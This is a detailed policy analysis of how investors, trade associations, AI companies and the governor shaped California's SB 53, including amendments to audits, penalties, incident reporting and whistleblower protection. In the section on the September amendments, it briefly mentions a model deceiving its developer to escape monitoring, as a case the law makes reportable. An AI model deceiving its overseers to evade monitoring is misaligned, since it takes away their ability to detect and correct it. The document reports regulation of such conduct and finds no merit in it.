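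Both firms also owned part of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. They presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy", and many of the companies they invest in are small. But OpenAI is one of the few developers subject to every duty under SB 53, so the firms also stood to gain from lighter rules for the largest companies. Their arguments about startups may still be right, but their stake in OpenAI could give them a reason to oppose even a bill that spared startups entirely.

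### The open campaign of 2024

Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign website against SB 1047, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised a letter in which startups warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener wrote to both firms, calling the claim about jail "categorically false" and "a scare tactic".

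In its 2 August reply, Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that SB 1047 required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, with no exception for startups. But it also explained that perjury in California requires a willful act and knowledge of the facts. A founder could therefore be prosecuted for lying about a known risk, but honestly failing to foresee a misuse would not be perjury. The firm's better argument was that lawyers would probably advise startups to list every imaginable risk, making the certificates less informative.

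The firm's evidence that SB 1047 would cover startups was mixed. The firm called the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs "largely meaningless" because several startups it had funded had raised more than that, but raising $100 million is different from spending it on training a single model. It also listed models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the level at which SB 1047 would cover a fine-tuned model. These were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4, and none came from a small company.

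Two other points in the letter were stronger. The computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold each year, so a fixed threshold would probably eventually cover smaller companies. SB 1047 covered some modified copies of large models with no minimum cost or amount of computing, which could affect startups that built on other companies' models.

### A quieter year

The two firms may have lobbied on SB 53 even though neither appears on the bill's position lists. The only organisation on the Assembly's September list that calls itself a fund, the Trevi Digital Assets Fund, supported the bill. The committee's staff did not quote its reasons.

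Spending figures add little evidence of how the investors opposed the bill. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the pro-regulation advocacy group Tech Oversight, reports that the American Innovators Network, the two investors' advocacy group, spent $40,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025. Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported about $200,000. But that period ended eight days before Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53, so the groups can't have spent any of this money fighting those duties in their final form.

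The newsletter also reports that the network aimed more than 90 digital advertisements at California over three months, at a cost of over $50,000. At least some were about a different bill. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes the network's advertisements against AB 1064, which dealt with children's use of AI companions.

Investors could still have taken part in the private talks over the September amendments. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said they involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. He did not mention investors, but "advocacy groups" could include a network that speaks for them.

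The most likely explanation for their low profile is that they had more important fights elsewhere. In Congress, the American Innovators Network supported a temporary pause on state AI regulation, which could have made a separate campaign against SB 53 unnecessary. In New York, the two firms were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto of the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in that state in 2025. SB 53 also threatened startups less than SB 1047 had, which gave the firms less reason to repeat their 2024 campaign.

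### The American Innovators Network

The American Innovators Network describes itself as the national voice of "Little Tech", meaning startups and small developers. Its statement *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* listed its partners as Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the technology companies Anyscale, Exowatt, Scale AI and Sourcegraph. In the statement, the network promised to organise supporters in all 50 states to lobby their senators for the pause.

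Its California campaign page, *Protecting California's Little Tech Innovators*, argues that startups lack the lawyers and lobbyists large companies use to deal with each new rule. A vague or overly broad law could therefore push small companies out of the market and give the large ones more power. The network wanted rules that were "clear, scalable, and designed to encourage innovation", but the page doesn't mention SB 53 or propose any changes to it.

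Most of the page is about the size of California's AI industry. According to the network, AI startups attracted over $110 billion in venture capital through July 2025, and California was home to 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies. A year earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had said the state was losing technology jobs and driving companies to Texas and North Carolina. Both descriptions could be accurate, since AI grew quickly while other technology businesses cut staff. The newer figures indicate how much California could lose, but not whether a disclosure law would cause the loss.

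The day after Newsom signed SB 53, Vanessa Day, executive director of the American Innovators Network, published a fairly mild response, *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). She said the network shared the bill's aim of making AI more transparent, but she objected to separate states regulating AI "at the model level," which she thought would create 50 different sets of rules and hurt startups.

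A month later, Day (2025) expanded on this in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, an article for the *San Francisco Business Times*. She pointed out that hospitals in Texas and financial firms in New York use models developed in California. Big Tech might be able to afford different rules in each state, she wrote, but innovators in "small labs and garages" could not. She also argued that early state laws often delay national ones, though she gave no example. She did not mention the $500 million revenue threshold in her statement or her article, or identify a duty in SB 53 that a small laboratory would struggle to meet.

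Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the law had "some thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). But he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought could squeeze out startups and entrench the largest companies. Lima-Strong also reports that CCIA and Chamber of Progress had called on Newsom to veto SB 53, a tactic Chamber of Progress had also used in 2024.

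### The constitutional argument

Andreessen Horowitz's most detailed case against state AI laws appeared on 2 September 2025, ten days before the Assembly passed SB 53. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, argued that many state AI bills risked violating the US Constitution. The firm had made a shorter version of this argument against SB 1047 the year before.

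The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, burden interstate commerce excessively, or control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. Perault and Ramaswamy set aside favouritism because few AI bills openly discriminate against companies from other states.

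Courts apply a test from the 1970 Supreme Court case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, which compares a law's burden on interstate commerce with its local benefits. They strike the law down if the burden is "clearly excessive". The word "clearly" favours the state, because a law can survive even if its burden somewhat outweighs its benefits.

The Supreme Court returned to the *Pike* test in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, and most of the affected farmers were in other states. The Court upheld the law. As Perault and Ramaswamy explain, it emphasised that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. They could also pass on at least some of the cost to customers. Three justices would have abandoned the test, but six wanted to keep it, so companies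 can still use it to challenge state laws.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers, especially small ones, lack the farmers' choices. A developer may be unable to leave a state, because another company can offer a service there that uses its model. This applies especially to open-source developers, which can't control who downloads their work. A developer also can't easily keep its compliance separate, since a safety assessment describes the whole model, not just its use in one state. Many AI products are free, so their developers have no price to raise.

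### How well the argument fits SB 53

The post never mentions SB 53. Perault and Ramaswamy apply their argument to New York's RAISE Act, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and AB 1018, the California bill on automated decisions. The TechCrunch report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* cites the post in its account of opposition to SB 53. The connection is reasonable because the same principles would apply, but the firm did not explain how SB 53 would fail the test.

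Its best argument against SB 53 would be about geography. Perault and Ramaswamy criticise AB 1018 because it is not limited to models developed or sold in California. SB 53's definition of a "frontier developer" has no such limit either. It covers any person who trains a large enough model, and the law counts a company's computing and revenue wherever they occur. At the September hearing, Wiener described a narrower law that would apply to companies doing business in the state.

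A court could adopt Wiener's reading without striking down any part of SB 53. In its 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 1047 by citing the presumption that a state's laws do not apply outside its territory, but a judge could use the same presumption to limit SB 53 to companies with a real connection to California. The Supreme Court also refused, in the pork case, to treat state laws as nearly always invalid when they have large effects in other states.

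Perault and Ramaswamy support their argument with a more recent decision, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices. That law controlled what manufacturers could charge wholesalers in sales outside the state. SB 53 requires a company to publish and report information rather than setting the terms of sales, although much of that information may concern decisions made and tests run in other states.

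The cost argument is weaker against SB 53 because it depends mostly on the difficulties of small companies. Perault and Ramaswamy write that large companies can absorb compliance costs and have other income that lets them keep prices steady. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which by the firm's own account can best afford to comply.

The firm's most serious example of a burden also doesn't apply to SB 53. Perault and Ramaswamy discuss a version of the RAISE Act that would have let New York stop a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 gives California no such power. A company can also publish one framework for the whole country, so being unable to write a separate one for California is a small burden.

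The benefits are harder to judge. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that these laws require paperwork and contain nothing that directly protects people from unsafe AI. That is not a good description of the RAISE Act they discuss, which bans the release of some models, but it fits SB 53 fairly well. A dangerous developer could comply with SB 53 by accurately describing weak precautions. Supporters would answer that California benefits from early incident reports and from knowing what companies have promised. A court would then have to weigh an uncertain benefit against a small burden, which favours the state under *Pike*.

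Perault and Ramaswamy also mention decisions in which a federal appeals court found that California's disclosure rules for social media burdened free speech. A free-speech objection could be a more serious problem for SB 53 because the objection does not depend on a company's size or location. Perault and Ramaswamy defer the question of whether AI disclosure laws violate the First Amendment.

### Does SB 53 burden startups?

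The Little Tech argument was fairly strong against the parts of SB 1047 that covered modified models. Under SB 53, however, coverage depends on the computing that a company has itself used, or intends to use, for training, according to the September analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A startup that adapts a model from OpenAI or Meta has no duties under the bill unless its own training passes the threshold of 10^26 operations.

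| Type of company | Duties under SB 53 | Possible penalty from the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Startup that builds on another company's model, with little training of its own | None | None |
| Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Short transparency report; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; no retaliation against whistleblowers | None |
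| Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus a published framework, risk summaries and an anonymous channel for employees | Up to $1 million per violation |

The companies in the middle row are the only startups that SB 53 directly affects, and there are probably few of them. Transformer suggests Safe Superintelligence as a possible example. The company was founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and is thought to train very large models without earning revenue. Such a company would have to publish the short transparency report for each new model it released, and could include it in a model card. It could afford to write the report, since it can pay for 10^26 operations.

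Incident reports could take more work, particularly for a company that has to investigate a possible loss of control. But a startup would have to do most of that investigation anyway, and the report can be short. Employees could also sue over retaliation, regardless of the company's revenue.

Perault and Ramaswamy support the Little Tech argument with a study of Europe's privacy law. After the law took effect, profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. This is good evidence that the same rules can hurt small companies more. But SB 53 gives small companies fewer rules, so the study has little bearing on it. McCune's warning about entrenching "the biggest players" has the same weakness, because the bill puts its heaviest duties on those players.

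Andreessen Horowitz had warned that falling computing costs could bring more startups above the thresholds in SB 1047. The same could happen with SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, but those startups would have only the lighter duties until their revenue passed a separate threshold. The Legislature could lower that revenue threshold only by passing another law.

The investors' most convincing objection concerned the laws that other states might pass next. McCune called the precedent the "biggest danger" of SB 53, according to GovTech, because other states could follow California and create 50 sets of rules that startups lack the resources to handle. New York's RAISE Act was already an example. The version its legislature passed had a threshold of $100 million in training costs and no revenue test, so it could have imposed its full duties on a startup with no income. Encode, which sponsored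 SB 53, also thought that each state law made the next one easier to pass, but saw this as a benefit.

This objection applies to state regulation in general, however carefully California protected startups. Two provisions of SB 53 are meant to limit the problem. One overrides local rules on frontier models, and the other lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents. Neither stops another state from passing a different law.

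The investors had more success with this argument in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI regulations. Andreessen Horowitz helped shape the order, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the firm. After his election to Congress in November 2026, Wiener continued to defend state laws and opposed broad federal preemption, arguing that states serve as laboratories, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He also wants a strong federal regulator, so he and the investors disagree more about what states may do after Congress acts than about whether it should act.

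### Leading the Future and Wiener's election

Andreessen Horowitz also helped start Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in late August 2025. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns. The network began with $100 million. Its other backers included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the network planned to support politicians who favoured the industry and oppose those it saw as holding AI back, in state and national elections.

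The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 less than three weeks after the announcement, which legislators might have read as a warning. The money was mainly for the 2026 elections. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, had each given $12.5 million by the end of January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The fund still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

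Its top target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost his congressional primary in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Encode's Nathan Calvin, an opponent of the fund, who argued that a backlash against it had turned Bores from a minor candidate into a close contender. Bores's defeat has several possible explanations and is poor evidence that supporting AI regulation loses a candidate votes.

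The best-documented AI money in Wiener's own race supported him. Public First Action, which favours AI regulation and gets much of its funding from Anthropic, reportedly contributed $3 million to support him in October 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). His opponents criticised the contribution. Wiener replied that he had earned the group's support by getting AI regulation passed before any other American legislator, Newsroom America reported. He won the seat in November, defeating Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's board of supervisors.

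Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, also helped Wiener, although he had fought him over AI. Tan gave $25,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that backed Wiener, according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026). One of Wiener's AI bills had angered Tan, but the two agreed about building more housing and opposed new taxes on billionaires and on companies with highly paid chief executives. Earlier in 2026 they had also worked together on a failed state bill to stop large technology companies from favouring their own products over smaller rivals' products. The bill would probably have benefited Y Combinator's startups.

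## Which amendments followed the lobbying?

After Wiener expanded SB 53 on 8 July 2025, legislators amended it three more times, on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, according to LegiScan. The July amendments mostly made the bill stricter. The September amendments removed or softened much of what had been added in July and met about half of the trade associations' main requests. But they also included several changes that CalChamber and its partners had not requested in July, and one that left contractors with less protection than those associations had proposed.

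### What the committee added in July

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the July amendments in their analysis for the 16 July hearing and wrote that Wiener had agreed to them. They justified most of the amendments by citing the Working Group report or comparing SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act.

One group of amendments dealt with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards. An example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The 8 July text required companies to describe their tests, but not to say which results would worry them. The amendments required a company to publish its thresholds, explain how it would tell whether a model had reached one, and state what it would do then. The first time a model crossed a threshold, the company had to report this to the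 Attorney General as a critical safety incident.

Staff also questioned the 15-day deadline for incident reports, because the RAISE Act allowed only 72 hours. They doubted that the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency. The amendments therefore required a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger, and to send the Attorney General the ordinary report later.

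The best-known addition was an annual audit requirement starting in 2030. Staff based it on the Working Group's support for independent evaluation, but the audit differed from what the group had described more than staff suggested. The group valued outside evaluators partly for "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers, and wanted many people with different backgrounds to look for risks. Under the amendment, each developer would hire its own auditor, who would check whether the company had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check, but would not independently search the model for dangers.

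In their letter for the same hearing, the sponsors did not ask for audits, thresholds or faster reports. As far as the public record shows, the amendments that strengthened the bill came from the committee rather than from supporting groups.

Two of the July changes helped companies: the revenue test of $100 million and the 30-day right to cure for a first minor violation.

| Committee amendment in July | September text |
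|---|---|
| Annual audits from 2030 | Removed |
| Published capability thresholds | Kept, for catastrophic risks |
| Report to the state when a model first crosses a threshold | Removed |
| Statement of whether the developer can shut down its models | Removed |
| Warning within 24 hours of an imminent danger | Kept |
| Catastrophic risk defined by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, instead of 100 | Kept |
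| Annual anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports | Kept |
| Ban on false statements about following one's own protocol | Kept, with a good-faith exception |
| Penalties in tiers, with a 30-day right to cure for a first minor violation | Replaced by a single maximum |
| Revenue test of $100 million | Raised to $500 million for the main duties |

### What legislators changed in September

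The Assembly Appropriations Committee dealt with 261 Senate bills in one hearing on 29 August. The chair, Buffy Wicks, announced that SB 53 would pass with amendments to remove the audits and raise the revenue test to $500 million, according to a transcript of the hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2025). She gave no reason for either change. The amended text appeared on 2 September.

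Wicks mentioned no other amendments. The privacy committee's staff later wrote that recent amendments had been printed late the previous week, so most of the remaining changes probably date from 5 September, when the Assembly amended the bill on the floor. For the second hearing, the committee's staff listed 13 changes since July as responses to the opposition but did not match any to a particular opponent.

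The changes widened the bill for some companies and narrowed it for others. A company with $60 million in revenue that had trained a frontier model had no duties under the 17 July text, but had the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer under the 5 September text. A company with $300 million in revenue had the full set of duties in July and only the lighter set in the final bill.

Large developers, however, could now disclose much less about each model. The July version of the bill required them to explain why they had decided to release the model and what the limits of their assessments were. They also had to say when outside evaluators had access to the model before its release and how much access they had, whether those evaluators were independent, and whether the company had restricted what they could tell the public or the government. The September version replaced these details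 with a summary of the risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The definition of a critical safety incident also narrowed. The July text included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and any case outside a test in which a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring. By September, unauthorised access and loss of control counted only if they led to death or bodily injury, and deception counted only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

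This was a significant loss, because a reporting system is most useful when it reveals problems before they hurt anyone. The Working Group had described how governments in other fields collect reports of "near misses" as well as accidents, in a passage that the committee's staff quoted in July. California may learn of some near misses through the final text's provision on deception, but a company does not have to report the theft of its model if it stops the thief before anyone is hurt.

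Companies also no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, only to send the state confidential summaries.

### How the requests compare with the results

The table below compares the main requests with the bill's texts of 17 July and 5 September. "CalChamber" refers to the July letter from CalChamber and its partners.

| Request | Who made it | July text | September text | Result |
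|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | CalChamber | Power to do so by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature | Granted |
| Leave out large companies' less powerful models | CalChamber | Included unless the company justified leaving them out | Only models above 10^26 operations | Granted |
| Exempt public information, federal operations and non-material contributions | CalChamber | No such exemptions | Exemptions for all three | Granted |
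| Drop the audits | CTA and BSA in letters, CalChamber in testimony | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits | Granted |
| Don't require reports of harmless access to model weights | BSA | Any unauthorised access | Only access that leads to death or injury | Granted |
| Simplify overlapping definitions | CalChamber | Three linked terms | Two terms | Largely granted |
| Accept model cards and summaries | CalChamber | Detailed transparency report | Summaries, which may be part of a model card | Largely granted |
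| Ban only intentional or reckless false statements | CalChamber | No test of intent | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Partly granted |
| Make the incident deadline flexible | CalChamber | 15 days | 15 days, with a right to amend the report | Partly granted |
| Protect contractors without calling them employees | CalChamber | Contractors protected as employees | Contractors not protected | Cut further than requested |
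| Decide coverage by a model's risk | CalChamber, Chamber of Progress | Computing and revenue | Computing and revenue | Refused |
| Allow 60 days to correct any violation | CalChamber | 30 days for a first minor violation | No right to cure | Refused |
| Limit responsibility for models that others modify | CalChamber | No clear limit | No clear limit | Refused |
| Allow redaction of other confidential information | CalChamber | Trade secrets, security and legal duties | The same grounds | Refused |
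| Leave the subject to Congress | CTA | State rules | State rules, with some room for federal ones on incidents | Refused |

The associations had much more success changing how the duties worked than changing who had them. They won simpler reports and narrower definitions, but the bill still determined coverage by computing power and revenue. However, the table gives every request one row, so counting the results would give the audits the same weight as the right to amend an incident report.

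Some of the matches are so specific that they are unlikely to be coincidences. In July CalChamber and its partners asked for the definition of catastrophic risk to exclude blackmail, theft by deception, "federation operation" (presumably federal operations), publicly available data, non-material contribution and cyber threats. The September text exempts lawful federal activity, information publicly accessible elsewhere, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

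The other three remained in the bill in narrower form. Under the July text, a model had a dangerous capability if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", or commit certain crimes with limited human intervention. By September, the cyberattack or crime had to take place with no meaningful human oversight, so helping a human hacker no longer counted. This change addressed the associations' complaint that ordinary software can also help hackers.

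The September text also requires large developers' new transparency reports to include almost exactly the high-level summary that the associations had suggested, plus a summary of the other steps the developers took under their frameworks. A company can put the whole report in a system card or model card.

The exception for false statements was a limited concession, because it covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless falsehood would therefore break the law, although the associations' wording would have allowed it.

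### How the penalties changed

The privacy committee's staff described the penalty change as a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Those figures are accurate, but they apply only to the most serious repeat violations.

The 8 July text left the penalty amounts blank. The committee then set separate maximums that depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it had created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

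| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in July | Maximum in September |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing with no material risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Suppose a company forgets to publish a transparency report and nobody is in danger. Under the July text, the Attorney General would have had to notify the company and, if this was its first such violation, give it 30 days to publish the report without penalty. The September text removed this grace period, so the company could in theory owe up to $1 million, although a court would probably set a much lower figure because the amount must reflect the severity of the violation.

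The change greatly benefits any company that repeatedly and knowingly hides serious dangers, because it cut the maximum penalty per violation for such a company by 90%. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

The final penalties are almost the reverse of what CalChamber and its partners asked for. They wanted the state to be lenient about paperwork errors and concentrate on material failures, which the July tiers did fairly well. They did not ask for a lower maximum in July, since the bill text then contained no amounts. If their lobbying caused the September change, they got a poor result for their more careful members. It seems more likely that someone else wanted a lower maximum, or that the drafters wanted a simpler clause and thought a low maximum made the tiers unnecessary.

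### How contractors lost their protection

The July text defined "employee" to include contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assessed such risks from reporting a danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

In July, CalChamber and its partners proposed the term "covered person" to keep contractors protected without calling them employees. The final bill instead uses "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves contractors out.

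The exclusion matters because companies often rely on outsiders to test their models. A large developer must tell the public how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Those testers may be best placed to know whether the description is true, but SB 53 does not protect them if they report a false one.

The associations' letters don't explain the change. In September they opposed any special whistleblower rules for AI, which would have included rules for contractors, but they did not mention contractors specifically. Encode's Sunny Gandhi said AI companies had separately warned Wiener's team that whistleblowers could reveal proprietary information. Companies could have worried about outside testers in particular, because testers may work for several competing developers. That is a plausible motive, but Gandhi did not say that any company had asked for the exclusion.

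### State costs and the end of the audits

Cost to the state is a poor explanation for removing the audits, although the Appropriations Committee is supposed to consider such costs and Wicks opened the August hearing by talking about California's budget problems. Developers would have hired the auditors themselves. The state would only have had to handle short summaries, starting in 2030, and deal with any auditor who broke the rules.

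Lobbying explains the change better. CTA had attacked the audits in a letter to Newsom on 12 August, and BSA had questioned them in a letter to the Appropriations Committee on 21 August, eight days before the hearing. The sponsors had also written to the committee, supporting the bill with the audits included, but its decision favoured the opponents.

Wicks's wording is weak evidence that the committee chose the amendments to SB 53. When she announced changes to four of Wiener's other bills, she called them "author" or "author's" amendments, but she said only that SB 53 would pass "as amended". Wiener may still have agreed to the changes beforehand. In either case, the associations, AI companies or the governor's staff could still have applied pressure.

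Cost may have played a larger part in moving incident reports away from the Attorney General. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted a cost estimate for an earlier version of the bill, in which he received the reports. His department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without extra money.

However, moving the work shifted the expense between offices without clearly saving money. The Assembly's floor analysis said the Office of Emergency Services' costs could be "in the low millions of dollars annually". The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands more for its yearly recommendations, and the Attorney General would still have enforcement costs.

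The move also shifted the work from the Attorney General, who is elected separately from the governor, to the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology, which are part of the governor's administration. Newsom's staff helped negotiate the final text and may have preferred to give the work to his own agencies, but there is no published account of them asking for it. The associations had independently objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine coverage.

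### What Anthropic and OpenAI may have changed

The $100 million revenue test is the amendment that can be traced most directly to a company. The privacy committee's staff described it as a threshold "recently referenced by Anthropic" and cited the company's 7 July proposal for AI transparency rules, which used the same figure. The committee added the test about a week after the proposal.

This shows where staff found the number, but not that Anthropic lobbied them to use it. Staff had another reason to add a second test, since the Working Group had warned against relying on computing power alone. Anthropic's proposal also does not explain the later increase to $500 million. The increase did not concede the main argument of CalChamber and its partners, who disliked thresholds based on company size. It most directly helped developers with annual revenue between the two figures.

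Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the floor amendments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED (2025) that the bill struck a good balance, partly because it distinguished between large and small companies. He also said it could go further but did not say which parts he would have strengthened, so his comment is weak evidence that Anthropic did not want every cut.

In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Anthropic's Jack Clark said the company had worked with Wiener on the bill to "help bring industry to the table and develop practical safeguards". Despite its headline, the article doesn't identify any amendment that a company obtained.

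The evidence linking amendments to lobbying was clearer for SB 1047 in 2024. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes Wiener as saying that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed" by Anthropic, though not everything it had requested. One of that year's changes replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. Wiener made no equally specific public statement about a company's part in the September amendments to SB 53.

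It is less clear whether OpenAI influenced the amendments. KQED's report on Anthropic's endorsement links to a Politico article whose web address describes Wiener amending the bill "with apparent input from OpenAI, others". OpenAI had certainly been trying to influence California's rules. According to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by Transformer, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted compliance with federal or international guidelines to be enough, even if those guidelines were looser than California's. Transformer also cites a mid-August Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic links.

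The final bill gave OpenAI only a small part of what Lehane wanted. The provision on equivalent federal standards covers only incident reports, excludes looser federal rules and doesn't extend to international agreements. It resembles OpenAI's request closely enough to suggest a compromise, but CTA and Anthropic also preferred federal rules, so the provision may not have come from OpenAI.

### The governor's part and Wiener's account

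Newsom could veto the bill, which gave him more power over the final text than any lobbyist had. Both Wiener and Encode's Adam Billen confirmed that his administration took part in the negotiations.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest models and to its applying strict standards "to even the most basic functions". The amendments that lightened smaller frontier developers' duties and removed large companies' less powerful models from SB 53 both fit these objections. But CalChamber and its partners had raised similar points, so either they or the governor could have prompted the changes.

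The lower maximum penalty fits Newsom's message less well, since he had written that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He may have changed his mind, or thought $1 million was severe enough for a law about disclosure, but nothing in his public statements suggests he wanted this cut.

After SB 53 passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote that it "enacts recommendations" of Newsom's Working Group of experts. Those recommendations explain the bill's outline well, but not several of the September changes. The experts had supported independent evaluation and broad incident reporting, and the amendments reduced both.

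The amendments also included changes that CalChamber had not requested in its July letter. One let the state override local rules on frontier models, and another excluded a fall in share prices from the $1 billion in damage that can make an incident catastrophic. A third added confidential summaries of internal risks, which the associations criticised in September. These changes are good evidence that either the associations were not the only people bargaining with Wiener or they asked for more in private than in writing.

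### What the sponsors kept

The amended bill would still turn large developers' voluntary safety commitments into law, the aim that Encode AI had stressed in July. The sponsors also kept mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection for employees and the plan for CalCompute.

The final September text is stricter than the July text in one important respect, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework and makes failure to do so a ground for a penalty. The July text required the developer to "write, implement" and publish a safety protocol. That wording arguably implied a duty to comply, but the explicit duty makes it harder for a company to treat its framework as a statement of good intentions.

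Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and describe the internal governance that ensures the frameworks are followed. An incident report must include whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. These additions partly make up for the loss of the audits, though they rely on each company to check itself.

In mid-July, SB 53's whistleblower provisions applied only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Later amendments extended them to employees of every frontier developer but removed protection for contractors.

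Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, told KQED at the signing that she was "incredibly proud" to have worked with Wiener and Newsom on the law. Her comment suggests that the sponsors considered the compromise acceptable. It doesn't show that they wanted the cuts, since a group has little reason to criticize a bill it sponsored on the day it is signed.

### Whether the opponents changed their minds

None of the trade associations publicly withdrew its opposition after the September amendments. Even CCIA, which had opposed the bill conditionally and thanked Wiener for his changes, called for a veto, according to Lima-Strong.

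KQED still named CalChamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents when Newsom signed the bill. Ahmad Thomas, the Leadership Group's chief executive, said his group would keep working with the governor and legislators to prevent "undue burdens" on innovative companies, but he did not attack the law directly.

AI companies were more welcoming. Anthropic had no registered position in July but supported the bill in September, and a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" after the signing. Neither company had been on the Assembly committee's list of opponents.

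The narrower bill also failed to win over Alexandra Macedo, a legislator who had wanted a compromise and in July had looked forward to supporting the bill on the floor. She cast the only vote against it when the privacy committee heard it again on 11 September, according to the Assembly's floor analysis.
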